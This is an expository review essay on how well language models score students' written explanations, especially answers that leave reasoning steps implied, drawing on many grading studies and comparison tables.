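The prompt probably made the models stricter. It reserved the top score for explanations whose cause-and-effect relationships are "seamless", but its example of a top answer doesn't mention how the shout gets from the astronaut's mouth to the helmet, or from the second helmet to the other astronaut's ear. The models therefore had to infer from one example which gaps matter. If GPT-4.1 applied "seamless" more literally than the expert did, that could explain much of its under-crediting. Rerunning the test without the word would be an easy way to check.

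Feser and Tschisgale scored vocabulary and sentence structure but did not record which steps each student left out, so their results can't show how many of GPT-4.1's errors came from implicit steps. Students who write weakly may also leave out more steps, in which case the measured effect of language would include some of the effect of missing steps. The researchers suggest an experiment that varies the language of an answer while keeping the understanding it shows the same. To test implicit steps as well, they could remove a step from a well-written answer and leave the rest unchanged.

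The results also come from one question, in one language, and the study included no language models from 2026. Stronger models may be better at recognising a correct idea in a clumsy sentence, but we can't tell from these results. Earlier evidence on language models is mixed. According to Feser and Tschisgale, Wang and colleagues found that language models give more weight to linguistic features than human raters do, while Rodrigues and colleagues found that content scoring was equally accurate for texts by native and non-native speakers.

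### Teachers have a similar bias

For the thesis, 21 physics teachers marked four of the printed answers while thinking aloud. The points they gave varied a lot:

| Answer | Physics | Language | Median points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Weak | 2.5 | 0–5 |
| B | Poor | Good | 1 | 0–3 |
| C | Good | Good | 5 | 3–5 |
| D | Poor | Weak | 0 | 0–1.5 |

Answer B wrongly claims that the astronauts can hear each other because their radios work better close together, but still got a median of 1 point. Answer D, which blames a poor "frequency" and repeats itself, got 0.

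These points aren't clear evidence of bias, because each teacher used their own marking scheme and could give points for good language. Feser and Höttecke (2021) point out in *Exploring the Role of Language in Physics Teachers’ Everyday Assessment Practice* that improving students' language is an aim of every school subject in Germany.

The teachers also compared the answers in pairs, once for physics and once for language. All 21 judged the physics in C to be better than in A. That verdict is defensible, since C explains more and scored 12 to A's 11 on the thesis's fuller scale for content. But in explaining their choice, eight teachers mentioned how much physics C contained, while twelve mentioned the quality of its language, although the question was about physics. Feser and Höttecke conclude that the teachers "moderately confound" content and language.

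Feser and Tschisgale suggest that the difficulty may therefore lie in the scoring task itself. Any scorer has to judge understanding through language, and so may end up using the language as a clue. The similarity between teachers and automatic scorers fits this idea, but the automatic scorers could also have picked up human habits of judgement, because the classifiers learned from a person's scores and the language models learned from human writing. Both explanations could be true, and the study can't separate them.

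In either case, having a teacher check a model's scores is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the teacher and the model may under-credit the same students. Feser and Tschisgale propose having a model flag weakly worded answers for a teacher, with a reminder to judge the physics separately from the language. Nobody has tested whether this would help teachers. GPT-4.1 had a similar reminder in its prompt but still under-credited the weaker writers more often.

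## Scoring by rubric when the reasoning is implied

The spacewalk study couldn't separate weak wording from missing steps, because nobody had recorded what each student left out. In *Implicit Phenomena in Short-Answer Scoring Data*, Bexte, Horbach and Zesch (2021) had already tried something similar, though with missing words instead of missing reasoning. They found places in students' answers to science and reading questions where the reader has to fill something in, wrote in the missing words, and checked whether an automatic scorer did better with the new versions.

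One question was about a graph of fertiliser use and bean harvests. A student wrote "3 is the perfect amount because 4 is too many", which Bexte and colleagues changed to "3 scoops is the perfect amount because 4 scoops is too many". People would give both versions the same score, but the scorer might not, because it was a classifier that relied on the words and short phrases in an answer. The table shows its agreement with human scores when the researchers trained and tested it on each version. Agreement is measured by quadratic weighted kappa in the first two rows and ordinary kappa in the others.

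| What the researchers made explicit | Answers | Original | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what a pronoun refers to ("he" → "Paul") | 100 | .20 | .21 |
| Words left out to avoid repetition | 100 | .50 | .53 |
| What something belongs to ("the sound" → "the sound of the bess beetle"), two questions | 40 | .69 | .72 |
| | 40 | .55 | .62 |
| Units, fertiliser question | 40 | .14 | .11 |
| Units, another question | 40 | .42 | .59 |

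Agreement rose on five of the six questions, but the samples are tiny. If chance agreement was about 40%, the largest gain, .17, amounts to about four answers out of 40.

Bexte and colleagues also describe a gap that is much closer to missing reasoning. In "The panda had dull fur. We took it to the vet", the reader has to supply "therefore". The researchers didn't mark these unstated links in the students' answers, so their experiment can't show what happens when a student leaves one out. Replications with large language models are hard to find. A modern model would probably have no trouble with "3 scoops", but it would be worth testing whether it can supply a missing "therefore".

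Some indirect evidence suggests that implied reasoning affects how well models score answers. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies that used language models to score answers to ten questions, including two of those in the table. Models agreed less with human raters on questions that depend on interpreting meaning, such as those about a story, than on science questions. The questions that human raters scored most consistently weren't reliably the easiest for models. The lower agreement can't be attributed to implied reasoning alone, because children's spelling and odd phrasing may also make answers harder to score, and many of the models are old.

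### Long wrong answers and short right ones

*Fine-tuning ChatGPT for Automatic Scoring of Written Scientific Explanations in Chinese* (Yang, Latif and colleagues, 2025) examines students' reasoning itself. This is a different team from the Yang and colleagues who studied two-hop questions. They collected 7,626 explanations from 1,593 students in Beijing, in Grades 8 to 12. The seven tasks included explaining why a bicycle pump gets warm and why ink spreads faster in hot water. Trained raters scored each answer 0 or 1 overall and 0 or 1 on each element of the explanation, such as whether it used the right theory. The researchers then trained a version of ChatGPT, apparently GPT-3.5 Turbo, on four fifths of the answers and tested it on the rest.

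The model gave the same overall score as the humans for 94% of answers to a question about extracting energy from seawater, but for only 80% on the bicycle pump and on a magnet falling towards a coil. They agreed on over 90% of answers to the ink task, and on between 80% and 94% for the other three tasks. The model's accuracy varied most when it judged whether the student's reasoning held together, from 75% for the pump to 96% for the seawater. These figures are hard to compare because Yang and colleagues don't report kappa, and chance agreement may have been much higher on some tasks than on others.

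The researchers also rated how complex the reasoning in each answer was. They give the full counts for one task, which asked students to explain why putting ice on a sealed flask of hot water makes the water boil again. The table covers the 97 answers that humans scored 0, so every disagreement is over-crediting.

| Reasoning in the answer | Answers | Over-credited |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 24 | 0 (0%) |
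| Medium | 41 | 7 (17%) |
| Complex | 32 | 11 (34%) |

The pattern was much the same elsewhere. In 29 of 30 comparisons across tasks and elements, the model scored weak answers less accurately when their reasoning was more complex. It tended to do the opposite with strong answers, giving too little credit to those that generalised or made a simple causal statement. That effect was smaller, and only 10 of the 30 comparisons were significant even at the lenient threshold of p < 0.1.

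Some of this is what you'd expect from any imperfect scorer. A wrong answer with complex reasoning is often nearly right, and a right answer with simple reasoning may have only just earned its mark, so both are close calls. But the average lengths of the answers, in Chinese characters, suggest that something else was going on too:

| | Model gave 0 | Model gave 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans gave 0 | 20 | 40 |
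| Humans gave 1 | 26 | 46 |

Answers that the model scored 1 were on average about 20 characters longer than those it scored 0, whichever score the humans gave. Among answers with the same model score, average length differed by only six characters between the two human scores. This suggests that the model learned to use length as a shortcut, but doesn't prove it, because longer answers usually contain more of the explanation and the averages come only from tasks where complexity had a significant effect.

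Yang and colleagues discuss four answers in detail, and two of them leave out a step. One is about the magnet: "The coil will exert resistance on the magnet because of energy conservation." The student doesn't explain that the moving magnet creates a current in the coil, and that the energy for that current comes from the magnet's motion. The raters gave this answer the mark for theory, but the model appears to have withheld it, even though the rubric requires only that the student use conservation of energy to explain the effect, and the student names it. The mark therefore didn't depend on inferring the missing step. The model may have marked down a stated idea because the explanation around it was so thin.

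The other answer, about ink, reads "There are gaps between molecules that allow for transmission." It never mentions that molecules move, which is the main point of the theory. Here neither the humans nor the model supplied the missing idea, and both gave the answer 0.

The other two answers state their reasoning. The model correctly credited a long explanation of the magnet that included an equation. It gave too much credit to an answer of more than 60 characters about ink, which claimed that heat makes "internal energy" turn into kinetic energy. The raters counted this claim as a misconception. The student wrote it out, so the model missed an explicit mistake and didn't have to fill in a missing step. None of the four examples shows the model giving a mark for a step it had supplied itself.

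The researchers suggest that Chinese writers leave more of their reasoning implicit than English writers do, and that this may be why accuracy was lower than in an earlier study in English. The two studies used different tasks and students, so language may explain little of the difference in accuracy.

### Rubrics that a model writes for itself

People can't easily see which criteria a model has learned from thousands of scored answers. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) asked Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, to write out its scoring rules for each of 12 middle-school science questions. They counted a rule as matching the human rubric if another program rated the similarity in meaning at 0.6 or more. Mixtral then scored 100 student answers per question with each version of the rubric.

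| Rubric Mixtral used | Match with human rubric (F1) | Same score as humans |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.8% |
| Its own, after seeing a human rubric for one other question | 0.58 | 49.2% |
| Its own, after seeing human rubrics for 11 other questions | 0.66 | 49.4% |
| The same, plus graded answers to this question | 0.35 | 48.4% |
| The same, plus a human description of each score level (without graded answers) | 0.75 | 54.6% |
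| The human rubric | 1.00 | 50.4% |

Showing Mixtral graded answers made its rubrics much less like the human ones. One question asked students to explain how their model (a drawing or description of the particles) shows that heating water changes its temperature and the movement of its molecules. After seeing graded answers, Mixtral wrote rules such as "The model shows the water molecules before and after heating." A student could satisfy that rule without knowing what heat does to molecules. Wu and colleagues call this a shortcut, because students who mention the right things usually also understand them.

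The human rubric raised accuracy, measured as agreement with the human graders, from about 35% to 50%, which still isn't good. Each question had two or three score levels, and the researchers chose equal numbers of answers from each, so guessing would be right between 33% and 50% of the time.

Wu and colleagues conclude that better rubrics lead to better scoring, citing a correlation of 0.94 between rubric quality and scoring accuracy. But that correlation comes from the six rows in the table, and four of the accuracy figures are within two points of each other. The keyword rubrics did almost as well as the human ones. Either keywords are a good guide to which students understand the science, or Mixtral applied every rubric so badly that their quality hardly mattered. To find out which, you'd need to score answers that contain the keywords but not the reasoning.

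Mixtral's best rubrics beat the human ones by only four points, perhaps because the model follows rules more easily when they are in its own style. However, it was given the human description of each score level when it wrote them. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) also reports mixed results from replacing human rubrics with model-written ones, this time with small Llama models. Its explanation is that a model working only from public information about a question may leave out distinctions that matter to the people who set it.

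In a 2025 University of Georgia article about the Mixtral study, Xiaoming Zhai, one of the researchers, describes a problem he calls "over-inferring". When a student mentions that the temperature rises, the model infers that the student knows the particles speed up, which a human grader wouldn't conclude from the answer. The model gives too much credit because it fills in a step the student didn't state. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a similar problem when models judge logical proofs. The 2024 version of the Mixtral paper gives only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how often over-inferring happened or whether the opposite error was more common.

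Even experts can disagree about how much to infer. One human-written rule rewarded students for explaining that air particles inside a ball move faster when the ball warms up. Mixtral's version rewarded them for explaining that the particles move slower when the ball cools, and Wu and colleagues' method counted this as a mismatch. The two rules are equivalent to a physicist, but the researchers point out that a student who describes the cold case may not know what happens in the warm one.

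### Do the reasons match as well as the scores?

A model can arrive at the right score for a bad reason, so it makes sense to compare reasons too. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, did this with 30 emails in Chinese by US college students who were learning the language. Seven models and a certified rater each scored the emails from 0 to 6 and explained their scores. The researchers used an embedding model to measure how similar the models' explanations were to the rater's, where 1 means identical. These are the results for five of the models:

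| Model | Agreement with the rater's scores (quadratic weighted kappa) | Similarity of explanations, same score | Similarity of explanations, scores one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Hua and colleagues write in their discussion that the models' explanations were consistently more similar to the rater's when the scores matched. Their figures show the opposite for six of the seven models, although one of the six had only one email in the last column. GPT-4o's scores agreed best with the rater's and Gemini 1.5's agreed worst, but GPT-4o's explanations were no more similar to the rater's than Gemini 1.5's were.

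The problem is probably the measure. Before comparing the explanations, the researchers deleted common words using a standard list, which includes "not" and "because". This makes "explains the effects of climate change" and "does not explain the effects of climate change" almost the same. The measure can detect that two explanations discuss the same topics, but it can easily miss that they reach opposite verdicts. The study therefore doesn't show whether the models scored for the same reasons as the rater, and because it used a language test, it is even weaker evidence about implied steps in science.

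Explanations are more useful when they tie each mark to the student's own words, because a teacher can then see whether the student wrote a step or the model added it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EDIT*, trained the small model Qwen3-8B to do something similar. In their main example, an ordinary model grader gives a four-mark answer two marks because it rejects two correct phrases that are worded differently from the mark scheme. To find such errors, the researchers checked which final mark the model was likely to give after each step of its reasoning. They treated the step that moved this mark furthest from the examiner's as the most likely source of the error. The model then rewrote that step using a checklist of marking points and quotations from the answer, and the researchers trained it on the corrected reasoning.

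On Chinese exam questions not used in the model's training, average quadratic weighted kappa rose from 0.73 to 0.79. But the model had the examiner's mark when it drew up the checklist, which encouraged it to find evidence for that mark whether or not the student had provided any. That might teach it to read steps into answers, and the overall kappa wouldn't necessarily reveal this.

### Deciding in advance what counts

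A grader often has to infer what a student meant because whoever wrote the rubric never decided how to score an omission. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026) describes a clear case in Thai law essays. The right answer to one question depended on an exception for people who act in good faith. Three candidates reached the right conclusion without naming the section of the law that contains the exception. They may have had it in mind, or they may have got there by luck or bad reasoning.

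The official marking rules don't cover this. Two of the three examiners gave these three essays 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 language models that marked the same essays, 22 were close to the two lenient examiners on average, and none consistently marked as low as the strict one. The models came from several companies and ranged from small to large, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro. Three essays is a very small sample, and the lenient reading may well be the better one. But anyone who asked several models for a second opinion would have seen them agree and could have missed that a qualified examiner thought the essays should fail.

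A rubric can settle such cases beforehand by listing the implied forms that earn the mark. Take the student who wrote that the coil resists the magnet "because of energy conservation", and suppose that a mark depends on explaining where the energy goes. The teacher could write this (invented) rule:

- **Accept:** The magnet's energy of motion becomes electricity or heat in the coil.
- **Also accept:** The coil resists the magnet because energy is conserved.
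- **Don't accept:** The coil slows the magnet down (no reason given).

With the second line, the model only has to recognise that the answer matches an example, instead of inferring what the student probably understood from very little evidence. This is much like giving a model two candidate warrants to choose from instead of asking it to write the missing premise. Matching still takes some inference, because another student might word the idea differently, such as "the energy has to come from somewhere". But it is easier, and a teacher can check it by comparing two sentences.

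The teacher has now done the hard part. Under the second line, every student who writes those words gets the mark, including one who has memorised the phrase and couldn't explain it. This makes the scoring consistent, but not necessarily right for each student. A model may also treat the list as complete and reject a good answer that isn't on it, as the grader in the four-mark example did.

None of these studies compares scoring with and without such a list. The closest test is Lin's *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), which used questions from Taiwanese national exams and the models GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. For 12 of the questions, Lin removed parts of the rubric and measured how consistently the models scored the same answers. Consistency here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than from which model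 is grading.

| What the models had | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria, where published | 0.880 |
| Official answer only, where published | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no real difference, but removing the official answers as well made the models disagree more and raised scores by about 7% of full marks. More reasoning also helped the models once the answers were gone, because they had to solve the questions themselves, or as Lin puts it, "grading turns back into answering". Removing the answers did little harm to the grading of questions that the models could easily work out, including one in mathematics.

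The models showed no sign of rewarding length when they had an official answer to compare against. One family of models wrote answers more than twice as long as the other's, but both earned about the same marks. In the Chinese explanations, by contrast, longer answers seemed to have an advantage.

Lin's result supports the view that matching is easier than open inference, but it may not extend to answers in which students leave reasoning unstated. Language models wrote all the answers, and they tend to spell things out. An official answer shows what a full explanation looks like, but not how much of it a student may skip. Detailed criteria could therefore matter more for a 14-year-old's two-line answer than they did in Lin's study. No human marked the answers, so the models' marks could have been consistently too strict or too generous.

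Two other studies also offer little evidence that a more detailed rubric helps. *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) found that three of four models scored English learners' essays about as accurately with a simplified rubric as with the full one. The fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was less accurate with the full rubric. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and Tang, 2026) found that Qwen 2.5-72B agreed well with experts on whether a science answer was right or wrong, but less well when the rubric had finer categories.

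These results are weak evidence about implied steps, because rubrics can be detailed in different ways. A rubric can describe a "good" essay at length and still leave the model to judge how good a particular essay is. Extra score levels add boundaries that the model can get wrong. If a rubric lists a particular omission as acceptable, the model has one less decision to make, but a very detailed rubric can lack any such rule. The Thai marking rules have eight levels, but the examiners still had to decide for themselves how much a missing section of the law should affect the mark.

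## Does failure on general text predict failure in scoring?

Models often miss unstated steps in general text, and students often leave steps unstated. It is tempting to conclude that models will misjudge students' answers for the same reason. The argument goes like this:

1. Language models often miss steps that a general text leaves unstated.
2. Scoring an explanation requires supplying the steps that the student left unstated.
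3. Both tasks draw on the same ability.
4. Therefore, models will miss students' unstated steps too, and will under-credit the answers that rely on them.

### Which model does the scoring

The first premise was true of many models up to 2025. GPT-5.1, for example, was not much better at identifying the members of causal chains in climate reports than a rule that ignored the text. Few of the tests have results for the best models of late 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on one set of causal questions suggests that some of the earlier failures no longer occur.

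A school won't necessarily use the best model, though. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) compared five models on maths conversations from Khan Academy, an online learning service. GPT-5.4 Nano, with its reasoning turned off, cost 27 cents per 1,000 scoring decisions and had a kappa of 0.75 with human raters. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost $3.88 and reached 0.79. The difference in kappa is so small that anyone scoring millions of answers has a good reason to choose the cheaper model, so the weaknesses of small models may matter for years after the best models have overcome them.

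### What the scoring scheme asks for

The second premise is false for a lot of scoring. If a grader only has to compare a final answer with a key, it doesn't need to infer missing steps, and a small model is enough. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), the small model GPT OSS 20B gave the same grade as Gemini 2.5 Pro on 99.25% of 2,000 maths answers.

Some impressive results come from tasks of this kind. In *Learning to Love Edge Cases in Formative Math Assessment*, Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o on 4,463 answers that were hard to mark automatically. The answers came from Rori, a maths tutor that students in several African countries use through WhatsApp. GPT-4o marked 97% of them correctly when it wrote out a chain of thought. But the answers were hard to mark mostly because of their format. For example, when asked for the missing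 number in "1/5 × 2/3 = _ /15", one student wrote "2/15" instead of "2". GPT-4o had the expected answer to compare with, and a program that used ordinary text-processing rules marked 96% correctly.

The chain of thought reduced under-crediting. GPT-4o rejected 15% of correct answers when it could reply only "yes" or "no", and 6% when it reasoned first. Some of the remaining errors occurred because GPT-4o looked at the steps too closely. Asked for 3² + 3¹, one student wrote "=6+6 =12". The human marker accepted this because 12 is right, but GPT-4o rejected it because the step 6 + 6 is wrong.

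A scheme can also list the points that earn credit in an essay. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), a model received a list of valid arguments and marked which ones each essay contained. It agreed with human graders on 95.5% of these decisions for texts written by a language model (a kappa of 0.81), and the researchers report similarly strong agreement for essays written by people. The model had to recognise arguments in someone else's words without having to work out what a good argument would be.

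Other scoring schemes forbid credit for anything unstated. *MA-Bench* (2026) tests how well models write operational plans, and its grader fails any item that a plan doesn't clearly satisfy. The grader doesn't see the background documents, so it has less material for filling gaps. Under a rule like this, a model that misses an implied step still gives the right mark, because supplying the step would give the plan credit it shouldn't get.

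One rubric can set different standards for different parts of an answer. In Savage and Rebello's (2025) *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions*, GPT-4o scored answers by more than 1,100 university students to three questions about energy and momentum. Students earned the claim mark by stating or implying the right outcome, but earned the reasoning mark only if they used physics principles appropriately to support the claim.

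One question was about the final height of two spheres that collide and stick together. A student wrote that solving it required both the energy and momentum principles. GPT-4o accepted the claim but not the reasoning, because the student hadn't explained how energy conservation applies after the collision. Savage and Rebello treat this verdict as correct. If the rubric had also given credit for implied reasoning, the same verdict might have given the student too little credit.

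The second premise therefore holds only when a scheme gives credit for implied reasoning and leaves the grader to decide what counts.

### Solving a problem and grading a solution

Testing the third premise requires results for the same models on both kinds of task. No study seems to have given the same models both an implicit-premise benchmark and a set of students' explanations to score. The closest evidence comes from mathematics. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, had nine reasoning models solve problems and grade solutions to them.

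The researchers spoiled the reasoning in correct solutions but kept the right answers. For each solution, they deleted an essential step, shuffled the steps, removed necessary information from the question, or had a model replace the reasoning with a circular argument. This produced 1,001 flawed solutions. The models graded each one from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as recognising the flaw.

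All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but OpenAI's o1 recognised only 25.2% of the flawed solutions and GPT-5 only 51.6%. Claude Fable 5 recognised the most, at 83.4%. All nine, including GPT-6 Astra, did poorly when a step was missing.

These models can produce the missing steps, since they solve nearly all of the problems. If grading drew only on that ability, they should have graded well. They also gave full marks to solutions with a gap, which is the opposite of the error the argument predicts.

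It's debatable how many of these grades were mistakes. The instructions listed "logical leaps" as a reason for a grade of 1, but none of the six worked examples lost marks for a missing step. A teacher might reasonably give full marks to a solution that skips something easy. Sun and colleagues gave an easier set of problems to 195 people, who recognised 74.5% of the flawed solutions overall but did little better than chance when a step was missing.

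One of the printed examples is similarly unclear. The problem is to find how many trucks Jeff has, given that he has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution surrounds the answer, 20, with invented principles such as "the Law of Categorical Consistency". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and wrote out the equation *t* + 2*t* = 60 as the student's reasoning. The researchers object that the student never wrote this equation, but the solution comes close to implying it by describing 20 as the number that completes the set of 60 when you double it to get the cars.

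There is better evidence that models relied on the final answer as a shortcut. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted, and added 1 to each final answer without changing the reasoning. The models then rejected 50% to 87% of these solutions, depending on the model. A wrong answer is a good reason to reject a solution, but the models had accepted the same gaps in reasoning when the answer was unaltered.

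This shortcut may not matter much for science explanations. In the spacewalk question, for example, students were told what the astronauts heard and had to explain it, so a grader couldn't use a correct final answer as a sign of good reasoning.

### More reasoning, but not always better grading

Lin also used the same models to answer and to grade. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna's exam answers improved from 79% of full marks to 93%, but the marks it gave to others changed by only 0.1 percentage points. The graders had a rubric, usually with an official answer, so they rarely needed to solve the problems themselves.

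Frohn's results with real students are less consistent. The models assessed 900 conversations, each about one of three high-school maths questions, and decided whether the student had met each of two or three criteria. The table shows the models' agreement (kappa) with the majority vote of three human raters at each level of reasoning.

| Amount of reasoning | GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
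|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or minimal | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.71 | – |
| Low | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| High | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

More reasoning helped on average, but it made no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a little reasoning was worse than none for the two smallest models. Without reasoning, the full GPT-5.4 agreed with the raters less than the cheap Nano version did. General ability evidently predicts grading ability poorly here. Frohn also cites Yoshida's finding that two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, scored essays less accurately than GPT-4o mini, partly because models tended to give higher scores than the experts did.

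Asking the same model seven times and taking the majority answer didn't help much either. It raised kappa by at most 0.02 over a single answer, because each model nearly always repeated its first decision. If a model misreads an implied step, it will probably misread it again.

These conversations also leave less to infer than most exam answers do. If a student's first reply doesn't meet all the criteria, an AI assistant asks further questions, up to a limit of four replies. A student who skipped a step because it seemed obvious gets a chance to state it.

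### Practice on one kind of answer

A model's grading can also depend on who wrote the answers. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models grade 224 solutions from real high-school exams and 224 solutions to the same problems written by language models imitating students. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the same score as the human expert.

| Grader | Students' solutions | Model-written solutions |
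|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% |

Two human markers gave the same score 82% of the time on a sample of 50 students' solutions, so vague marking rules can't explain most of the models' disagreements. The gap between the two columns is another reason to doubt Lin's results, which come only from model-written answers.

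Mao and colleagues examined 64 solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro's score was at least two points off. In 26, the main problem was how heavily to penalise a mistake, and Gemini often gave unearned partial credit. In 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic, such as a missing condition. In the other 18, unusual formatting or skipped steps confused it. Gaps therefore caused errors in grading too, but often by making the model too generous.

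Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a particular task, weakens the link between general ability and scoring even more. According to Hardy, the best systems for a well-known set of ten short-answer questions combine several models fine-tuned for a single question, while GPT-4 with only a prompt did far worse than the systems of 2012. But the fine-tuned models don't transfer well to other questions. If a model's success on one short-answer question is a poor predictor of its success on the next, its score on a test of newspaper arguments or climate reports is probably an even worse one.

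### Errors in both directions

One finding does fit the original argument. *S-GRADES* (2026), which compares models across several collections of graded student work, found that the hardest short-answer collection was one whose answers were brief and left a lot unspecified. But low agreement could mean the models were too strict or too generous. If the argument is right, they should be too strict, as GPT-4.1 was with the spacewalk answers, but other scoring tasks show no consistent pattern.

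Grévisse (2024), in *LLM-based automatic short answer grading in undergraduate medical education*, had GPT-4 grade 2,288 answers from 12 medical courses in Luxembourg. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average grade was 0.65, compared with 0.68 for the human examiner. But GPT-4 made larger errors at both ends of the scale. It often took marks off answers that the examiner considered completely right, and it gave a median of a third of the marks to answers that the examiner considered completely wrong.

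As in the spacewalk study, errors at the ends of the scale can go in only one direction. But ordinary mistakes wouldn't explain why so many wrong answers received a third of the marks. GPT-4 may have treated something in them as partial understanding. Length may also have influenced its grades, which had a correlation of 0.22 with answer length, compared with 0.05 for the examiner's grades. Both correlations are weak, though. Most questions also had only one human grader, so some of the examiner's grades may have been wrong.

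On longer problems, GPT-4 clearly scored solutions too high. *Trojsten Benchmark* (Zahradník and Šuppa, 2025) used Slovak high-school competition problems in maths, physics and programming. GPT-4 turned each official solution into a rubric and used it to score about 120 model-written solutions out of 10. Competition organisers scored the same solutions with the same rubrics. The average absolute difference between GPT-4's scores and theirs was 1.05 points, and GPT-4's scores were 0.9 points higher on average. These two figures imply that over-crediting accounted for about 93% of the total difference. On 50 real students' solutions, GPT-4 gave 1.1 points more than the original markers had.

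The clearest example of explanations getting too much credit comes from a logic tutor, although a model wrote the explanations. In *The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints*, Tithi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) took 1,050 unfinished proofs from logs of students' past homework and had DeepSeek-V3 write a hint for the next step in each, with an explanation. The students never saw these hints. Two experts and a model grader rated the explanations from 1 to 4 on four criteria, including "subgoaling", which was whether the explanation showed how the step would help with the rest of the proof.

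| Criterion | Experts' average | Model grader's average | Kappa between experts | Kappa between model and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 3.90 | 3.81 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Clarity | 3.09 | 2.92 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Justification | 2.24 | 2.39 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Subgoaling | 1.66 | 2.47 | 0.79 | 0.16 |

These are quadratic weighted kappas. The model grader did worst on the criterion that depends most on the wider reasoning. One hint, for example, is to derive *F* because it will simplify another line and bring the student closer to the conclusion. A grader that can work out the rest of the proof might fill in a plan that the hint doesn't explain, and so give the hint too much credit. But Tithi and colleagues didn't examine why the grader's scores were so high.

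In Savage and Rebello's physics survey, GPT-4o seems to have had almost no bias toward leniency or strictness. It marked 33%, 27% and 45% of answers to the three questions fully correct, while a human grader who scored a fifth of them gave 34%, 30% and 45%. This is reassuring for a lecturer who wants to know how a class did, but on the second question, kappa between the two was only 0.65. If GPT-4o passed about the same share of the answers that the human also scored, they must have disagreed on about one answer in seven, with lenient and strict errors nearly cancelling out.

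### Why overall agreement can mislead

Even a direct measure of agreement can hide trouble with implied steps. Suppose a model agrees with an expert on 90% of the answers that state every step and on 60% of those that leave one implied. Its overall agreement then depends on the class:

| Class of 100 students | Agreement on explicit answers | Agreement on implied answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
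| A fifth leave a step implied | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 84% |
| Half leave a step implied | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 75% |

The same model looks much worse in the second class, and a school that tested it on the first class would have no warning of this. Even in the first class, 8 of the 16 errors are in scoring the 20 students who left a step implied. If the expert and the model each give credit to half of the answers of each kind, kappa is 0.80 for answers that state the step and 0.20 for answers that imply it.

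An overall figure of 84% would also result if the model agreed with the expert on 84% of the answers that state every step and 84% of those that leave a step implied. Implied steps would then cause it no particular difficulty. To distinguish this from a model that does worse when a step is implied, researchers would have to label which answers leave a step implied, and few of the scoring studies do.

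Human scores for individual steps may also be unreliable. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which is about how students evaluate online information, reports that human raters often disagreed on single criteria but agreed more on overall scores. A study of implied steps needs raters to agree on similarly detailed decisions.

### A direct test

The simplest test would use pairs of answers that differ only in whether one step is stated. For example:

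- **Stated:** There is more CO2 in the air, and plants use it for photosynthesis, so they grow more.
- **Unstated:** There is more CO2 in the air, so plants grow more.
- **Control:** There is more CO2 in the air, and scientists measure it every day, so plants grow more.

The control is as long as the first answer but doesn't include the missing step. If a model gives the control more credit than the unstated version, it is probably rewarding length.

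Several experts and the model would score all the answers by the same rubric. Different experts would score the two answers in each pair, so that nobody could compare them. The model shouldn't see the experts' scores. When Grévisse included the examiner's grade in the prompt, the median difference between GPT-4's grade and the examiner's fell from 17% of the marks to zero.

Suppose the results looked like this (the figures are invented):

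| | Experts give credit | Model gives credit |
|---|---|---|
| Step stated | 95% | 93% |
| Step unstated | 60% | 35% |
| Drop | 35 points | 58 points |

Experts also give less credit when a step is missing, so a drop in the model's scores would not by itself show that it handles unstated steps differently. The extra 23 points beyond the experts' drop would indicate that it does. If the model's scores dropped less than the experts' scores, the model would be giving too much credit when steps are missing.

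Sun and colleagues came close to this design by having models grade both complete solutions and copies with a step missing. But they treated every deletion as a flaw and didn't include experts' judgements of which deletions a reader could fill in. Their results therefore can't show whether a model that accepted an incomplete solution was reasonably giving it the benefit of the doubt or missing an error.

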